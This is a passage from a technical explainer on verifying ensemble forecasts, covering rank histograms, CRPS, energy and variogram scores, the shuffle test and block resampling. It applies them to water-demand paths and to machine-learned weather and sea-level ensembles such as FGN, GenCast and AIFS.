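Small irregularities in the rank histogram mean little. A year of daily forecasts from a 19-member ensemble should produce each of the 20 ranks about 18 times, with a standard deviation of about 4, so bar heights between 10 and 26 are unremarkable.

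Allen and colleagues also warn that errors in different conditions can cancel. If forecasts are slightly too high in winter and slightly too low in summer, the histogram for the whole year can look flat, so the utility should plot the seasons separately.

### Spread and error

Another check compares the spread of the members with the error of their mean. Let s² be the variance of the M members, calculated with the divisor M − 1. If the members and the observation are independent draws from one distribution with variance σ², then s² averages σ². The squared error of the ensemble mean averages σ² + σ²/M, because the mean of M draws is itself off by chance. The forecaster should therefore calculate

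√((1 + 1/M) × average of s²) / root mean squared error

and compare it with 1. Without the factor 1 + 1/M, a perfect ensemble of 10 members would have a ratio of 0.95 and seem slightly too narrow. With 50 members the correction is only 1 per cent. If the software calculates the variance with the divisor M, the factor becomes (M + 1)/(M − 1).

A ratio of spread to root-mean-square error below 1 can come from bias as well as from too little spread. A constant bias of half a standard deviation raises the mean squared error by about a quarter, which lowers the ratio to about 0.9 even if the spread is right. A ratio of 1 can also result from averaging over days with too much spread and days with too little. Grouping the days by predicted spread and calculating the ratio for each group shows whether the days with more predicted spread are in fact more uncertain.

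### Proper scores and the CRPS

A scoring rule gives each forecast a number that depends on the forecast distribution and the outcome. Lower is better here, although some papers reverse the sign, among them Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*. A rule S is proper if, whenever outcomes Y follow a distribution G, no other forecast F has a better expected score than G:

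E[S(G, Y)] ≤ E[S(F, Y)].

A proper scoring rule is strictly proper if the two expected scores are equal only when F = G. Under a proper rule, forecasters can't expect to improve their score by issuing a forecast that differs from what they believe.

The average distance between the members and the observation is not a proper score, because a forecast with no spread can score better than the true distribution. If demand has a standard normal distribution, members drawn from that distribution are on average 1.13 from the outcome, while members all placed at the median are on average only 0.80 away.

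The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) corrects this by subtracting half the average distance between two members. For a forecast distribution F and an outcome y,

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|,

where X and X′ are independent draws from F, and 1{y ≤ z} is 1 if y ≤ z and 0 otherwise. For an ensemble x₁, …, x_M, the sample formula is

(1/M) Σ |x_i − y| − (1/(2M²)) Σ Σ |x_i − x_j|.

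Suppose three members forecast demand of 10, 12 and 14, and the outcome is 13. The average distance from the members to the outcome is 5/3. The distances between members, counting each pair in both orders, add up to 16, so the CRPS is 5/3 − 16/(2 × 3²) ≈ 0.78. The CRPS has the same unit as demand, and for a single-number forecast it equals the absolute error. It is strictly proper for distributions with a finite mean, and it depends on both calibration and sharpness.

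### The fair version for small ensembles

The sample formula treats the members as the complete forecast distribution. If they are only a small random sample from that distribution, the formula favours ensembles that are too narrow. Ferro's *Fair scores for ensemble forecasts* shows this with a one-member ensemble and an event that has a 1 in 4 chance. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurs and 0 if not. A member drawn from the correct distribution scores 3/8 on average, while one that always predicts no event averages a better (lower) score of 1/4.

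The CRPS has the same fault. When outcomes are standard normal and the ensemble has 10 normal members, the ordinary sample formula gives the best average score when the ensemble's standard deviation is 18 per cent too small. With 50 members, the best-scoring standard deviation is 4 per cent too small.

The error arises because the double sum includes the zero distance between each member and itself. The fair version leaves these zeros out of the average by replacing M² with M(M − 1):

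(1/M) Σ |x_i − y| − (1/(2M(M − 1))) Σ Σ |x_i − x_j|.

In the example with three members, the fair score is 5/3 − 16/12 = 0.33. Its expected value is the score that an infinitely large ensemble from the same distribution would get. The formula needs at least two members, and Ferro shows that no useful fair score exists for a one-member ensemble.

The right version of the score depends on what the forecaster wants to judge. According to *Ensemble forecasts*, part of the documentation for the scoringrules software package, users generally have to decide from the members they receive, so by default the package scores the ensemble as issued. The fair version is better for judging the underlying model, or for comparing a model run with 10 members against one with 50. Ordinary scores reward a system for good probabilities at its current ensemble size even if they would be bad at another size, according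 to *ensemble verification and extreme events*, a set of slides from ECMWF, the European weather centre.

The fair formula above also assumes that the members are random draws. The ordinary formula is appropriate for members placed at equally spaced percentiles, since these are not random draws. Ferro cites a proof that an ensemble of M members gets the best expected CRPS when its members lie at the percentiles (i − ½)/M. This may partly explain why equally spaced percentiles beat random draws in Lakatos's comparison of copula methods.

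### The energy score and the variogram score

Averaging the CRPS over 24 hours gives a proper score for the joint forecast, but not a strictly proper one, because any dependence between the hours gives the same average. The energy score extends the CRPS to whole paths by replacing the distance between two numbers with the distance between two paths:

ES(F, y) = E‖X − y‖ − ½ E‖X − X′‖,

where ‖x − y‖ is the square root of the sum over all steps of (x_h − y_h)². The sample formula and the fair version follow in the same way. For 1,000 trajectories, the second term requires about half a million distances per forecast, so Ziel and Berk (2019), in *Multivariate Forecasting Evaluation*, suggest using only some of the pairs when the ensemble is large.

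The energy score is strictly proper, so only the correct joint distribution has the best expected score. But an incorrect one can score almost as well. In Kley-Holsteg and Ziel's water-demand study, removing all dependence between hours worsened the score by only 1.6 per cent.

Scheuerer and Hamill proposed the variogram score in *Variogram-Based Proper Scoring Rules for Probabilistic Forecasts of Multivariate Quantities* because of this weakness. It compares the differences between steps in the observed path with those the ensemble predicts:

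VS(F, y) = Σ w(h,k) (|y_h − y_k|ᵖ − E|X_h − X_k|ᵖ)², summed over all pairs with h < k.

The forecaster estimates the expected value by averaging over the ensemble members. The weights w(h,k) can emphasise certain pairs of steps, and the power p is usually 0.5, 1 or 2. Some formulas count every pair in both orders, which doubles the score.

Suppose demand at two steps has a joint normal distribution with equal means, variances of 1 and a correlation of 0.8. The difference D between the steps has a variance of 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.4. Under the variogram score with power 2, the correct forecast predicts a squared difference of 0.4. Its expected score is the variance of D², which is 2 × 0.4² = 0.32. A forecast that treats the steps as independent predicts a squared difference of 2, and its expected score is 0.32 + (2 − 0.4)² = 2.88.

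| Forecast correlation | Energy score | Variogram score, power 2 | Variogram score, power 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (correct) | 0.843 | 0.32 | 0.077 |
| 0 (independent) | 0.868 | 2.88 | 0.182 |
| 1 (aligned) | 0.855 | 0.48 | 0.505 |

Assuming independence raises the energy score by 3 per cent and multiplies the variogram score with power 2 by nine. But power 2 barely penalises the aligned forecast, which predicts no difference between the steps. With power 0.5, the aligned forecast is clearly the worst of the three, because this power gives more weight to small differences. The usual default is 0.5, and the documentation of a scoring function that uses it, *variogram_score_multivariate*, adds that lower powers make the score more robust to outliers.

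The variogram score uses only the differences between steps, so it misses any error that all steps share. A forecast that is 5 units too high all day gets the same score as one without the bias. Adding an uncertain offset that stays constant along each trajectory also leaves the score unchanged. If the forecaster wrongly redraws the offset every hour, the score does change, because the redrawn offsets add to the differences between hours.

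Researchers disagree about which score better detects wrong dependence. Scheuerer and Hamill found the variogram score distinctly more sensitive to errors in correlation, in simulations and with wind forecasts for five sites in Colorado. In *Evaluating the Discrimination Ability of Proper Multivariate Scoring Rules*, Alexander, Coulon and colleagues (2021) simulated commodity prices, exchange rates and interest rates from eight models fitted to real data. The variogram score with power 0.5 was best overall at distinguishing the true model from the others, ahead of powers 1 and 2 and the energy score. They also cite an earlier study of two normal variables by Pinson and Tastu, in which forecasting no correlation when the true correlation was perfect changed the energy score by only 7 per cent.

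Ziel and Berk reply that the percentage change is the wrong measure, because a 3 per cent rise on almost every forecast is stronger evidence than a large average rise that comes from a few days. They therefore used the Diebold–Mariano test, which divides the average difference between two forecasts' scores by its standard error. In a simulation with 512 forecasts of two uncorrelated variables, the energy score gave a test statistic of about 4 or more when the forecast correlation was at least 0.4. The variogram score with power 1 reached that level only when the forecast correlation was at least 0.6, though it did better when the true correlation was high.

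Ziel and Berk are right about percentages, but their simulations used normal distributions and thousands of members per forecast, and operational forecasters rarely have either. None of these comparisons shows which score works better on 24-hour demand paths. Calculating both is safest because the energy score detects shared errors that the variogram score misses. Besher and colleagues similarly found that one model can be the best calibrated, another the sharpest and a third the most accurate.

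### Rank histograms for whole paths

Scores rank forecasts but don't show what is wrong with them. A multivariate rank histogram can help identify the problem. To build one, the forecaster turns each path into one number, called a pre-rank, and ranks the observed path's pre-rank among those of the members. The histogram should again be flat.

An early method, from Gneiting and colleagues in 2008, counts how many paths lie at or below each path at every step, then ranks the observed path by its count. It fails over long horizons because paths cross, so most get the same count and the forecaster has to break the ties at random. Thorarinsdottir, Scheuerer and Heinz (2013), in *Assessing the Calibration of High-Dimensional Ensemble Forecasts Using Rank Histograms*, simulated ensembles with half the correct standard deviation. With 15 steps, the histogram of these ranks looked nearly flat, as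 it would for a calibrated ensemble.

They proposed two alternatives. Let r_h be the rank of a path's value at step h among all M + 1 paths, including the observed one. The average rank is

(1/H) Σ r_h,

and the band depth, which is largest for paths near the middle of the ensemble, is, up to a constant,

(1/H) Σ (M + 1 − r_h)(r_h − 1).

If the steps within each member are too weakly related, the member's high and low ranks average out, while the observed path stays high or low for longer. The histogram of average ranks is then U-shaped. Too much dependence produces a hump. An ensemble that is too narrow at each step also produces a U, so the histogram's shape is evidence about dependence only if the single-step histograms are flat.

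Thorarinsdottir and colleagues tested this on 823 days of temperature forecasts for Berlin, with 12 lead times up to 72 hours. They corrected the forecasts at each lead time and joined the lead times in three ways, which gave similar single-step distributions. Joining them independently produced clearly U-shaped histograms. Ensemble copula coupling was much better, but the observed paths were still outliers somewhat too often. Drawing all 12 errors together, using their past correlations, gave nearly flat histograms.

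No pre-rank detects everything. In one of their simulations, the true correlations oscillated around the forecast ones, and the errors cancelled in the average rank. Allen and colleagues therefore recommend several simple pre-ranks, each for one property: the mean of the path, its variance and its smoothness. For smoothness they use

−γ/s², with γ = Σ (x_h − x_{h+1})² / (2(H − 1)),

where s² is the variance of the path around its own mean. A smoother path has a higher value. If the observed path usually ranks near the top, the members jump too much from hour to hour. For water demand, the forecaster should subtract the normal daily cycle first, because otherwise the cycle would dominate both γ and s².

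### Scoring what the user needs

The tank operator needs the distribution of total demand, so the most direct check is to add up each trajectory and treat the totals as an ordinary ensemble for a single quantity. All the single-step checks then apply to the totals. In *Proper scoring rules for multivariate probabilistic forecasts based on aggregation and transformation*, Pic, Dombry and colleagues (2025) give a general framework for building proper scores from transformed quantities like these, and recommend using several scores because a proper score isn't necessarily informative.

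In the toy process, treating the hours as independent raises the expected CRPS of the 24-hour total by 14 per cent, from 11.9 to 13.5. The effect is even clearer in the rank histogram. The observed total should fall outside the range of a 19-member ensemble on one day in ten, but with independent hours it does so on about half of all days.

The same mistake has a different effect on the daily maximum, which matters for the outlet main. Treating the hours as independent tends to make the members' maxima too high, so the observed maximum ranks low too often. A forecaster who saw only the histogram of these ranks might mistake the problem for a bias in the hourly forecasts.

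### The shuffle test

The shuffle test measures how much the dependence in an ensemble contributes to its score. Howard and Barnes (2026), in *Do AI Forecast Ensembles Sample the Correct Conditional Distribution?*, use it for dependence between tide gauges, but it works equally well for steps:

1. Score the original ensemble against the observed path.
2. At each step, reassign the values to the members at random, with a new random order for every step.
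3. Score the shuffled ensemble against the same path. Repeat with several shuffles and average the results.
4. Average the difference between the original and shuffled scores over all past forecasts.

Shuffling the ensemble members independently at each step removes the dependence between steps without changing the distribution at any step, so any difference in the score comes from that dependence. If the score doesn't change, either the dependence adds nothing or the score is insensitive to it.

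The forecaster can distinguish these cases by repeating the test with simulated outcomes. To do this, the forecaster removes one trajectory from each past ensemble and uses it in place of the observed path, so the remaining members have the correct dependence by construction. If shuffling still makes no difference, the score is too insensitive or the dependence is too weak to matter. If shuffling worsens the score with simulated outcomes but not real ones, the ensemble's dependence doesn't match reality.

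An ensemble can pass the shuffle test and still have the wrong dependence, because the test only compares it with independence. In the two-step example, shuffling the aligned forecast worsens its variogram score with power 2 from 0.48 to 2.88, so the forecast passes easily. With power 0.5, shuffling improves the score from 0.505 to 0.182, which shows that the dependence is wrong.

### How much evidence a record contains

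A utility that issues a 24-hour forecast every hour has 8,760 forecasts after a year, but 365 separate days of demand. Forecasts issued an hour apart share 23 of their 24 hours, so they tend to have similar errors. Suppose the difference between two models' scores is a sum of independent hourly contributions, and each hour contributes the same amount to every forecast that includes it. The differences for forecasts k hours apart then have a correlation of 1 − k/24, and the standard error of the average is about √24, or 4.9, times what it would be if the forecasts were independent.

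The simplest remedy is to score one forecast a day, so that no two overlap. Forecasters who want to use them all can resample in blocks:

1. List the differences between the two models' scores in order of time.
2. Divide the list into blocks of consecutive forecasts, such as two weeks each.
3. Draw blocks at random, with replacement, until the new list is as long as the original, and calculate its average.
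4. Repeat this 1,000 times. The middle 95 per cent of the averages is an approximate confidence interval.

Each block keeps neighbouring forecasts together, so the interval reflects their dependence. Blocks should be longer than the horizon and than a typical spell of unusual weather. But the longer the blocks, the fewer there are to draw from, and a year contains only 26 two-week blocks. Howard and Barnes used blocks of three weeks for forecasts issued weekly.

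Thorarinsdottir and colleagues warn that overlap also complicates formal tests of whether a rank histogram is flat, because these tests usually assume independent cases. For a utility that wants to monitor its forecasts continuously, Allen and colleagues recommend e-values, which remain valid however often the forecaster checks the results. With 19 members, each rank has a chance of 1/20 if the ensemble is calibrated. If earlier ranks suggest that the highest rank has a chance of 3/20, another observation in that rank has an e-value of 3. For forecasts that don't overlap, the forecaster can multiply the e-values over time. If the ensemble is calibrated, the chance that the product ever reaches 20 is at most 5 per cent.

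Resampling cannot make up for a lack of extreme events, because a record of nine floods gives information about only nine floods, however often it is resampled. In the toy process, the total exceeds its mean by more than 30 on 7.8 per cent of days. Suppose a rival forecast always gives this event a 5 per cent chance. The expected difference between the two forecasts' Brier scores is so small that it takes about 1,470 independent days, or four years, to reach twice its standard error. Even a forecast that gives the event practically no chance takes about 190 days to detect. For a flood that occurs once a year, the record may never be long enough.

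Selecting only the days on which an extreme occurred makes the evaluation worse, because a forecast that always predicts disaster then scores best. The ECMWF slides instead use a threshold-weighted CRPS, which integrates only over values above a threshold u. It includes every day, so false alarms still count. In a multivariate rank histogram, however, some cases can be uninformative. If the pre-rank is the share of hours above a threshold, and neither the observed path nor any member exceeds it, the rank is purely random. Allen and colleagues note that the forecaster can leave such cases out.

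### From symptoms to causes

The table lists common patterns and the errors that most often cause them. Several errors can occur together, so the forecaster should correct the single-step distributions before interpreting the rows about paths.

| Symptom | Likely causes |
|---|---|
| U-shaped histograms at single steps, spread–error ratio below 1 | Missing estimation uncertainty or model error; shocks based on fitted residuals; uncorrected bias |
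| Humped histograms at single steps, ratio above 1 | The same error counted twice, for example by adding parameter draws to out-of-sample errors |
| Sloping histograms at single steps | Bias in the model or its inputs |
| Flat histograms for the year but not for each season | Errors that cancel; spread that does not adapt to conditions |
| Ratio near 1 at the first step but falling with lead time | Carry-over too weak; a constant offset left out or redrawn at every step |
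| Single steps calibrated, but the total has a U-shaped histogram | Steps joined independently; an offset or input error treated as new noise each hour |
| Single steps calibrated, but the total has a humped histogram | Members sorted at each step; rank order taken from past days in different seasons |
| Single steps calibrated, but the observed maximum ranks low too often | Too little dependence between steps |
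| Good variogram score, but a poor score for the total | A bias or an uncertain offset shared by all steps |
| Shuffling makes no difference to the score | Members already independent between steps; dependence too weak to matter or wrong; a score insensitive to dependence |
| Fair CRPS much better than the ordinary CRPS | Too few members |
| Good results that suddenly deteriorate | A retrained model with an old error record; conditions absent from the data used for fitting |

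## Judging ensembles from machine-learned weather and ocean models

Weather services now produce some of their ensemble trajectories with neural networks instead of physical equations. A water utility could use such an ensemble by running its demand model once with each member's temperature path. The resulting forecast of a week's demand would be realistic only if the members' hot spells were the right length. Most published scores for these networks cover one place and one lead time at a time, so they give little evidence about the length of hot spells.

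### How a learned model produces a trajectory

The networks learn mostly from ERA5, the reconstruction of past weather. A network takes the current state of the atmosphere, and often the previous one, and draws a random next state. The forecaster feeds that state back in and repeats this until the end of the forecast period. The toy process works the same way, except that its state is one number instead of many global maps. FGN, the Google DeepMind model in *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*, draws about 87 million values at each six-hour step and takes 60 steps to cover 15 days.

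This recursion samples the joint distribution only if each one-step distribution is right and the input states contain everything relevant. Suppose unusually dry soil keeps a region hot for three weeks. If the input states omit soil moisture, a model that draws new noise at every step cannot carry information about the dry soil from one step to the next, and its hot spells will tend to be too short.

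GenCast, an earlier Google DeepMind model, samples the next weather state by diffusion. During training, its developers add random noise to a real state, and the network learns to recover the original from the noisy version and the two preceding states. To make a forecast, the network starts from pure noise, different for each ensemble member, and removes a little at a time until a sharp map remains.

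Diffusion training teaches a network how values at different places are related, because a network that ignores the correlation makes larger errors in training. Suppose the values at two places have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8, and the added noise also has variance 1. If the noisy values are a and b, the best estimate for the first place is 0.40a + 0.24b. If the places were independent, it would be 0.50a. But diffusion forecasts are slow to produce, because each one takes 20 to 50 or more rounds of refinement, according to *Controllable Probabilistic Forecasting with Stochastic Decomposition Layers* (Schreck, Chapman and colleagues, 2025).

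FGN and AIFS-CRPS, a model from ECMWF, need only one pass through the network per step. Their developers run the network several times from the same start with different random inputs, score the results against the real next state using a version of the CRPS, and adjust the network to lower the score. For two members x₁ and x₂ and an outcome y, the fair CRPS is

½|x₁ − y| + ½|x₂ − y| − ½|x₁ − x₂|.

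This score is zero if the outcome lies between the two members, and otherwise equals the outcome's distance from the nearer one. Members that are too close together often both fall on the same side of the outcome. Members that are too spread out also score badly, because both will sometimes land far from the outcome on the same side.

Lang, Alexe and colleagues (2024) point out in *AIFS-CRPS* that if one of the two members equals the outcome exactly, the other can take any value without affecting the fair CRPS. They therefore trained their model on a blend of 95 per cent fair CRPS and 5 per cent ordinary CRPS. The model outperformed ECMWF's physics-based ensemble for most variables and lead times in the medium range (up to about two weeks).

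### What forecasting centres run

ECMWF has run the second version of its learned ensemble since 12 May 2026. According to ECMWF's *AIFS ENS v2*, the ensemble has 51 members and runs four times a day, with each forecast covering 15 days in six-hour steps. When ECMWF introduced this version, it stopped its experimental runs of Aurora, FourCastNet, GraphCast and Pangu-Weather. On 4 December 2026, *AIFS-SUBS* (Snell, 2026) announced experimental ECMWF forecasts up to six weeks ahead.

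NOAA, the US weather agency, runs a learned ensemble called AIGEFS. NOAA's *NCEP AIGEFS/HGEFS Operational Verification* describes it as a version of Google DeepMind's GraphCast that starts from the states of GEFS, NOAA's physics-based ensemble. AIGEFS has 31 members and, according to NOAA (2025), uses about 9 per cent of the computing resources of GEFS at the same resolution. NOAA (2025) rated the two as comparable, but the verification page reports an extra day of skill for AIGEFS.

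NOAA also pools the 31 learned members with 31 from GEFS, and reports that this hybrid consistently outperforms both ensembles. Each trajectory comes from a single model throughout, so the hybrid is an equally weighted mixture of whole trajectories. Its spread includes the differences between the two models' forecasts.

### FGN's two sources of randomness

FGN uses separate mechanisms for epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. It represents epistemic uncertainty with four networks trained from different random starting weights. Each network produces a quarter of the ensemble (14 of the 56 members in tests) and generates every step of its own trajectories. An error peculiar to one network therefore persists throughout its trajectories, as a constant offset should.

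To represent aleatoric uncertainty, the model draws 32 new standard normal numbers for each member at every step. These numbers adjust the scaling of values inside the network in the same way at every point on the globe. AIFS-CRPS also feeds noise into its scaling layers, but draws separate numbers for each point of its internal grid, which has 40,320 points in the finer version.

Four networks give only a rough estimate of epistemic uncertainty, because a variance estimated from four roughly normal values has a relative standard error of 82 per cent. The networks can also differ in stability. One of the original four sometimes produced unstable forecasts, so the developers trained a replacement.

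Using several networks may matter little for forecasts at single lead times. In *Sonny-ENS*, Cheon (2026) built an ensemble from three much smaller networks and found that using only one of them worsened the average CRPS by 0.8 per cent. The effect on a total over several lead times could be larger, as the effect of the constant offset was in the toy process.

### Why a score for single values leaves the dependence open

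The FGN paper acknowledges that separate models, one for each location, could achieve the best possible CRPS everywhere and still produce no correlation between locations.

*A multi-scale loss formulation for learning a probabilistic model* (Lang, Leutbecher and Maciel, 2025) uses sine waves to show that the CRPS, calculated point by point, can miss an error in wavelength. The real wave and the eight forecast waves all have the same height, and each has a random starting position. The values at any one point therefore have the same distribution whatever the wavelength, so the CRPS is no worse if the forecast waves are half or twice as long as the real one. Splitting each wave into coarse, medium and fine parts and scoring the parts separately gave the correct wavelength the best score.

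Two versions of AIFS-CRPS were trained, one with the ordinary loss and one with a multi-scale loss that also scored coarse and fine detail separately. Their CRPS results were nearly identical, but the version trained with the ordinary loss had too much small-scale variation in its maps. ECMWF adopted a multi-scale loss for its current operational ensemble.

FGN's developers attribute its realistic maps to the small number of random inputs. A simplified linear version shows how this could work. Suppose the 32 inputs affect the forecast at each place through a list of 32 coefficients, one per input. The variance at a place is the squared length of its list, and the correlation between two places is the cosine of the angle between their lists. A score for single values, such as the CRPS, determines the lengths but not the angles. With only one random input, two places would have a correlation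 of either 1 or −1, and the CRPS would be the same in both cases.

The constraint is therefore not enough on its own, and the design of the rest of the network also matters. FGN applies the same weights at every location, so the random numbers tend to affect its forecasts in similar ways in places with similar weather. The developers speculate that, under these constraints, learning how the weather in different places is related is the easiest way to improve all the single-value scores at once, but they acknowledge that this provides no guarantee.

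Training over several steps can also expose errors in the dependence between values. Suppose the average of the values at two places determines the value at a third place one step later. If the two values have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8, their average has variance 0.9. A model that treats them as independent gives the average a variance of only 0.5. The CRPS for the first step would not reveal this error, but the forecast for the third place would have too little spread at the second step.

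FGN's final training stages cover up to eight steps, or two days, and those of AIFS-CRPS cover three days. Ephrati and Woodfield (2025), in *Trajectory learning for ensemble forecasts via the continuous ranked probability score*, used a similar method for Lorenz '96, summing the CRPS over every step of a trajectory. This method gave better short-range forecasts than fitting the model to instantaneous rates of change. But multi-step training can't be the main reason for FGN's results, because a smaller, single-network version trained without it still outperformed GenCast on almost every measure.

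Training on a joint score is a more obvious remedy, but the choice of score matters. *On the sensitivity of machine-learned probabilistic weather forecast models* (Lang, Leutbecher and Hatfield, 2026) compares twelve training losses. The ordinary CRPS and an energy score for the whole globe both constrained small-scale variation poorly. Scoring several spatial scales separately helped much more, and the weights given to different scales and variables mattered more than the choice of multivariate score. All the losses scored one variable and one forecast step at a time, although Lang and colleagues suggest extending them to neighbouring times.

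### FGN against GenCast

FGN's developers compared it with GenCast on forecasts for 2023, using 56 members from each. To test dependence between places, they calculated each member's average and maximum over areas 120 to 3,828 kilometres across and scored these values with the CRPS. They also scored quantities that combine two forecast variables.

| Quantity | FGN's average improvement over GenCast |
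|---|---|
| CRPS at single grid points | 6.5% |
| CRPS of area averages | 8.7% |
| CRPS of area maxima | 7.5% |
| CRPS of wind speed, from its two components | 4.8% |
| CRPS of the difference in geopotential between two pressure levels | 7.8% |

FGN had the better CRPS for 99.9 per cent of single-value targets and area averages, and for 99 per cent of area maxima. Its advantage in the joint tests shrank at longer lead times.

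These results show that FGN forecasts areas better than GenCast, but not how much of the gain comes from better representing the dependence between places. A model with a more accurate average forecast at every point would also tend to forecast area averages better, even if its correlations were no more accurate. The developers could separate the two effects by applying the shuffle test to both models and comparing how much each model's area score depends on the links between places.

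Some of FGN's maps, especially of humidity high in the atmosphere, contain faint honeycomb patterns that match the network's internal mesh. The developers suspect that using 32 random numbers may constrain the maps slightly too much and create false local correlations. Using more might remove the patterns, but it might also weaken the constraint that the developers credit for FGN's realistic dependence.

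Later results suggest that good scores do not require FGN's design. Cheon's networks get their randomness from dropout, which switches off random parts of the network at each 12-hour step. In forecasts for 2022, this ensemble had an average CRPS 2.2 per cent better than GenCast's, after less than three days of training on a single graphics processor. FGN's CRPS was a further 6.3 per cent better. These comparisons assess each value separately, so they do not show which design best represents the dependence between values.

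### Sea level at eight tide gauges

Howard and Barnes found a case where good single-value forecasts came with a poor joint distribution. They trained a diffusion model to forecast weekly sea level 2, 4, 8 and 12 weeks ahead at eight gauges from Maine to Florida. They made 500-member forecasts from 184 starting weeks between 2022 and 2025 and compared them with 500 random draws from the same calendar weeks from 1993 to 2018.

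Skill is 1 minus the ratio of the forecast's score to that of the climatological draws, so positive values mean an improvement. The CRPS skill was positive at every gauge and lead time. The energy skill was positive at short lead times and slightly, but not significantly, negative at 8 and 12 weeks. The variogram skill was negative at all four lead times.

In the shuffle test, removing the dependence between gauges made the model's variogram score much worse, so the dependence it had learned was better than none, but not good enough to match the climatological draws. The worst pair was Atlantic City and the Battery in New York, where sea levels have a correlation of 0.98. Howard and Barnes think the model made this pair move together too closely.

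Negative variogram skill is strong evidence that the joint distribution is wrong. The variogram score is proper, so the correct distribution given the current state cannot have a worse expected score than climatology. Ensemble size does not explain the result, because with the ordinary formula, sampling error raises the expected score of a correct 500-member ensemble by only 0.2 per cent, and the reference was the same size.

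However, errors in the marginals might explain the deficit instead of wrong dependence. Suppose two gauges have normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.98, and the forecast is right except that it is 0.2 too high at one gauge. This bias raises the expected CRPS at that gauge by 2 per cent. It raises the expected variogram score for the pair, with the power of 0.5 that Howard and Barnes used, by 27 per cent, because the real difference between the gauges is usually small. Correcting each gauge's forecasts separately and repeating the test would show how much of the deficit comes from the marginals.

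Rising sea level may also exaggerate the gap between the CRPS skill and the variogram skill. Howard and Barnes describe removing the mean and the seasonal cycle, but not a long-term trend. If the data still contain one, draws from 1993–2018 would be too low for 2022–2025, and a model that starts from the current sea level would easily gain CRPS skill. It would gain no variogram skill from a rise that all gauges share, because the variogram score uses only differences. However, such a rise would not explain why the variogram skill is negative.

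The confidence intervals are also less reliable at lead times of 8 and 12 weeks, because the resampling blocks are only three weeks long.

### What a gap between the two skills can show

Howard and Barnes tested whether more training data would help, using a simpler, single-scale version of Lorenz '96 with 40 variables. They trained the diffusion model on the equivalent of 0.7 to 170 years of weather. At a lead time of 5 days, CRPS skill and variogram skill both improved with more data, but variogram skill was always lower. At 10 days, CRPS skill kept increasing with more data while variogram skill stayed near zero. A simple linear model showed the same pattern.

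Howard and Barnes also calculated the ratio of variogram skill to CRPS skill at 5 days, which was 0.75 for the diffusion model. For ensembles that ran the true equations from altered starting states, the ratio was 1.02 with tiny alterations and 0.91 with alterations large enough to match the diffusion model's spread. A network that gives a single forecast for each altered starting state did worst, with ratios between 0.42 and 0.58. They conclude that learned models have a structural weakness in representing dependence.

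This conclusion assumes that a perfect forecast would have similar skill on both scores, but the expected ratio depends on how predictable the outcome is. Suppose outcomes are jointly normal and the forecaster can predict a share s of the variance, both at each place and in the differences between places. If the forecaster issues the correct joint distribution, the CRPS skill is 1 − √(1 − s). The variogram skill is lower unless s is large, because the size of a difference is harder to predict than a value.

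| Predictable share of variance | CRPS skill | Variogram skill, power 0.5 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.26 |
| 50% | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.62 |
| 60% | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| 80% | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.94 |
| 90% | 0.68 | 0.70 | 1.03 |

Every forecast in this table is perfect, yet the ratio ranges from 0.26 to 1.03, so a ratio of 0.75 is not by itself evidence of wrong dependence. A correct forecast could also have modest CRPS skill and near-zero variogram skill at a lead time of 10 days, and the variogram skill might even be slightly negative in a small ensemble. With 20 members, the number Howard and Barnes used to study the effect of training data, sampling error raises both ordinary scores by 5 per cent. Against a very large reference ensemble, the skills in the first row would then fall to 0.06 and −0.02.

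The comparison with the true equations is more informative, but ensembles with the same spread can still differ in skill. Lorenz '96 is deterministic and the diffusion model receives the exact starting state, so a perfect forecast would have no spread. The ensembles from the true equations start from states scattered around the exact one. The true trajectory therefore starts at the centre of the ensemble, so the ensemble mean is probably more accurate than the spread suggests. This higher skill could explain part of the difference between 0.91 and 0.75.

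A fairer test would perturb the real starting state in the same way as the members, and choose the size of the perturbations so that both ensembles had the same CRPS skill. If the diffusion model still had lower variogram skill, there would be much stronger evidence that it represents dependence poorly.

The networks were also small. The sea-level model has three hidden layers and learned from about 1,350 weeks of data, whereas each of FGN's four networks has about 180 million parameters. The Lorenz experiments varied the amount of data but used the same small diffusion network, so they do not show whether a larger one would close the gap. Howard and Barnes also did not test FGN, GenCast or AIFS-CRPS. Their sea-level result shows that a learned ensemble can fail in this way even with a good CRPS.

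### Evidence across lead times

FGN's area tests and the sea-level study both measure dependence at a single lead time. FGN's tropical cyclone evaluation comes closer to testing whole paths, because a tracking program follows each storm from step to step. FGN's average track was about as accurate three days ahead as GenCast's was two days ahead. But the evaluation compares positions separately at each lead time, so it does not test whether a member that is too far west on day 3 stays too far west for the right length of time.

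Developers of learned weather models have often relied on weaker checks than scores for whole trajectories. *FourCastNet 3* (2025) checks whether training on the CRPS produces ensemble members that behave realistically in space and time by inspecting maps from one member at 6 hours, 15 days and 60 days. The maps stay sharp, which rules out obvious blurring, but they are too far apart in time to show whether a heatwave lasts too long.

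The growth of spread with lead time gives some indirect evidence. Beucler, Neelin and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Pathways from Weather to Climate*, warn that in some learned models small differences between starting states fail to grow as they would in the real atmosphere. Cheon's ensemble looks better. Over three days, its spread in a standard measure of large-scale flow grew 4.2-fold near 50 degrees north but only 1.5-fold at the equator, which broadly matches the pattern that atmospheric physics predicts. Realistic growth is encouraging, but two ensembles whose spreads match at every lead time can still differ in how their forecasts at one step relate to those at the next.

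More direct tests come from downscaling, in which a network adds local detail to a coarse climate simulation. *EnScale* (2025) compared the autocorrelation of downscaled output, meaning the correlation between values at successive times, with that of a detailed regional climate model. Its network had too little autocorrelation for every variable, especially temperature, when it had no link between days. The version with the link came closest to the regional model of all the methods tested. The paper notes that too little autocorrelation can make averages over several days vary too little, which is the error that would matter to the utility.

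Learned models can also make weather too persistent. *Beyond Resolution* (2026) tested an emulator with a noise level that users can adjust at run time. Higher noise reduced the autocorrelation of precipitation at every lag from one hour to one week. At the lowest noise levels, precipitation was too persistent at lags beyond one hour. Another emulator in the study had too little persistence at lags up to 12 hours.

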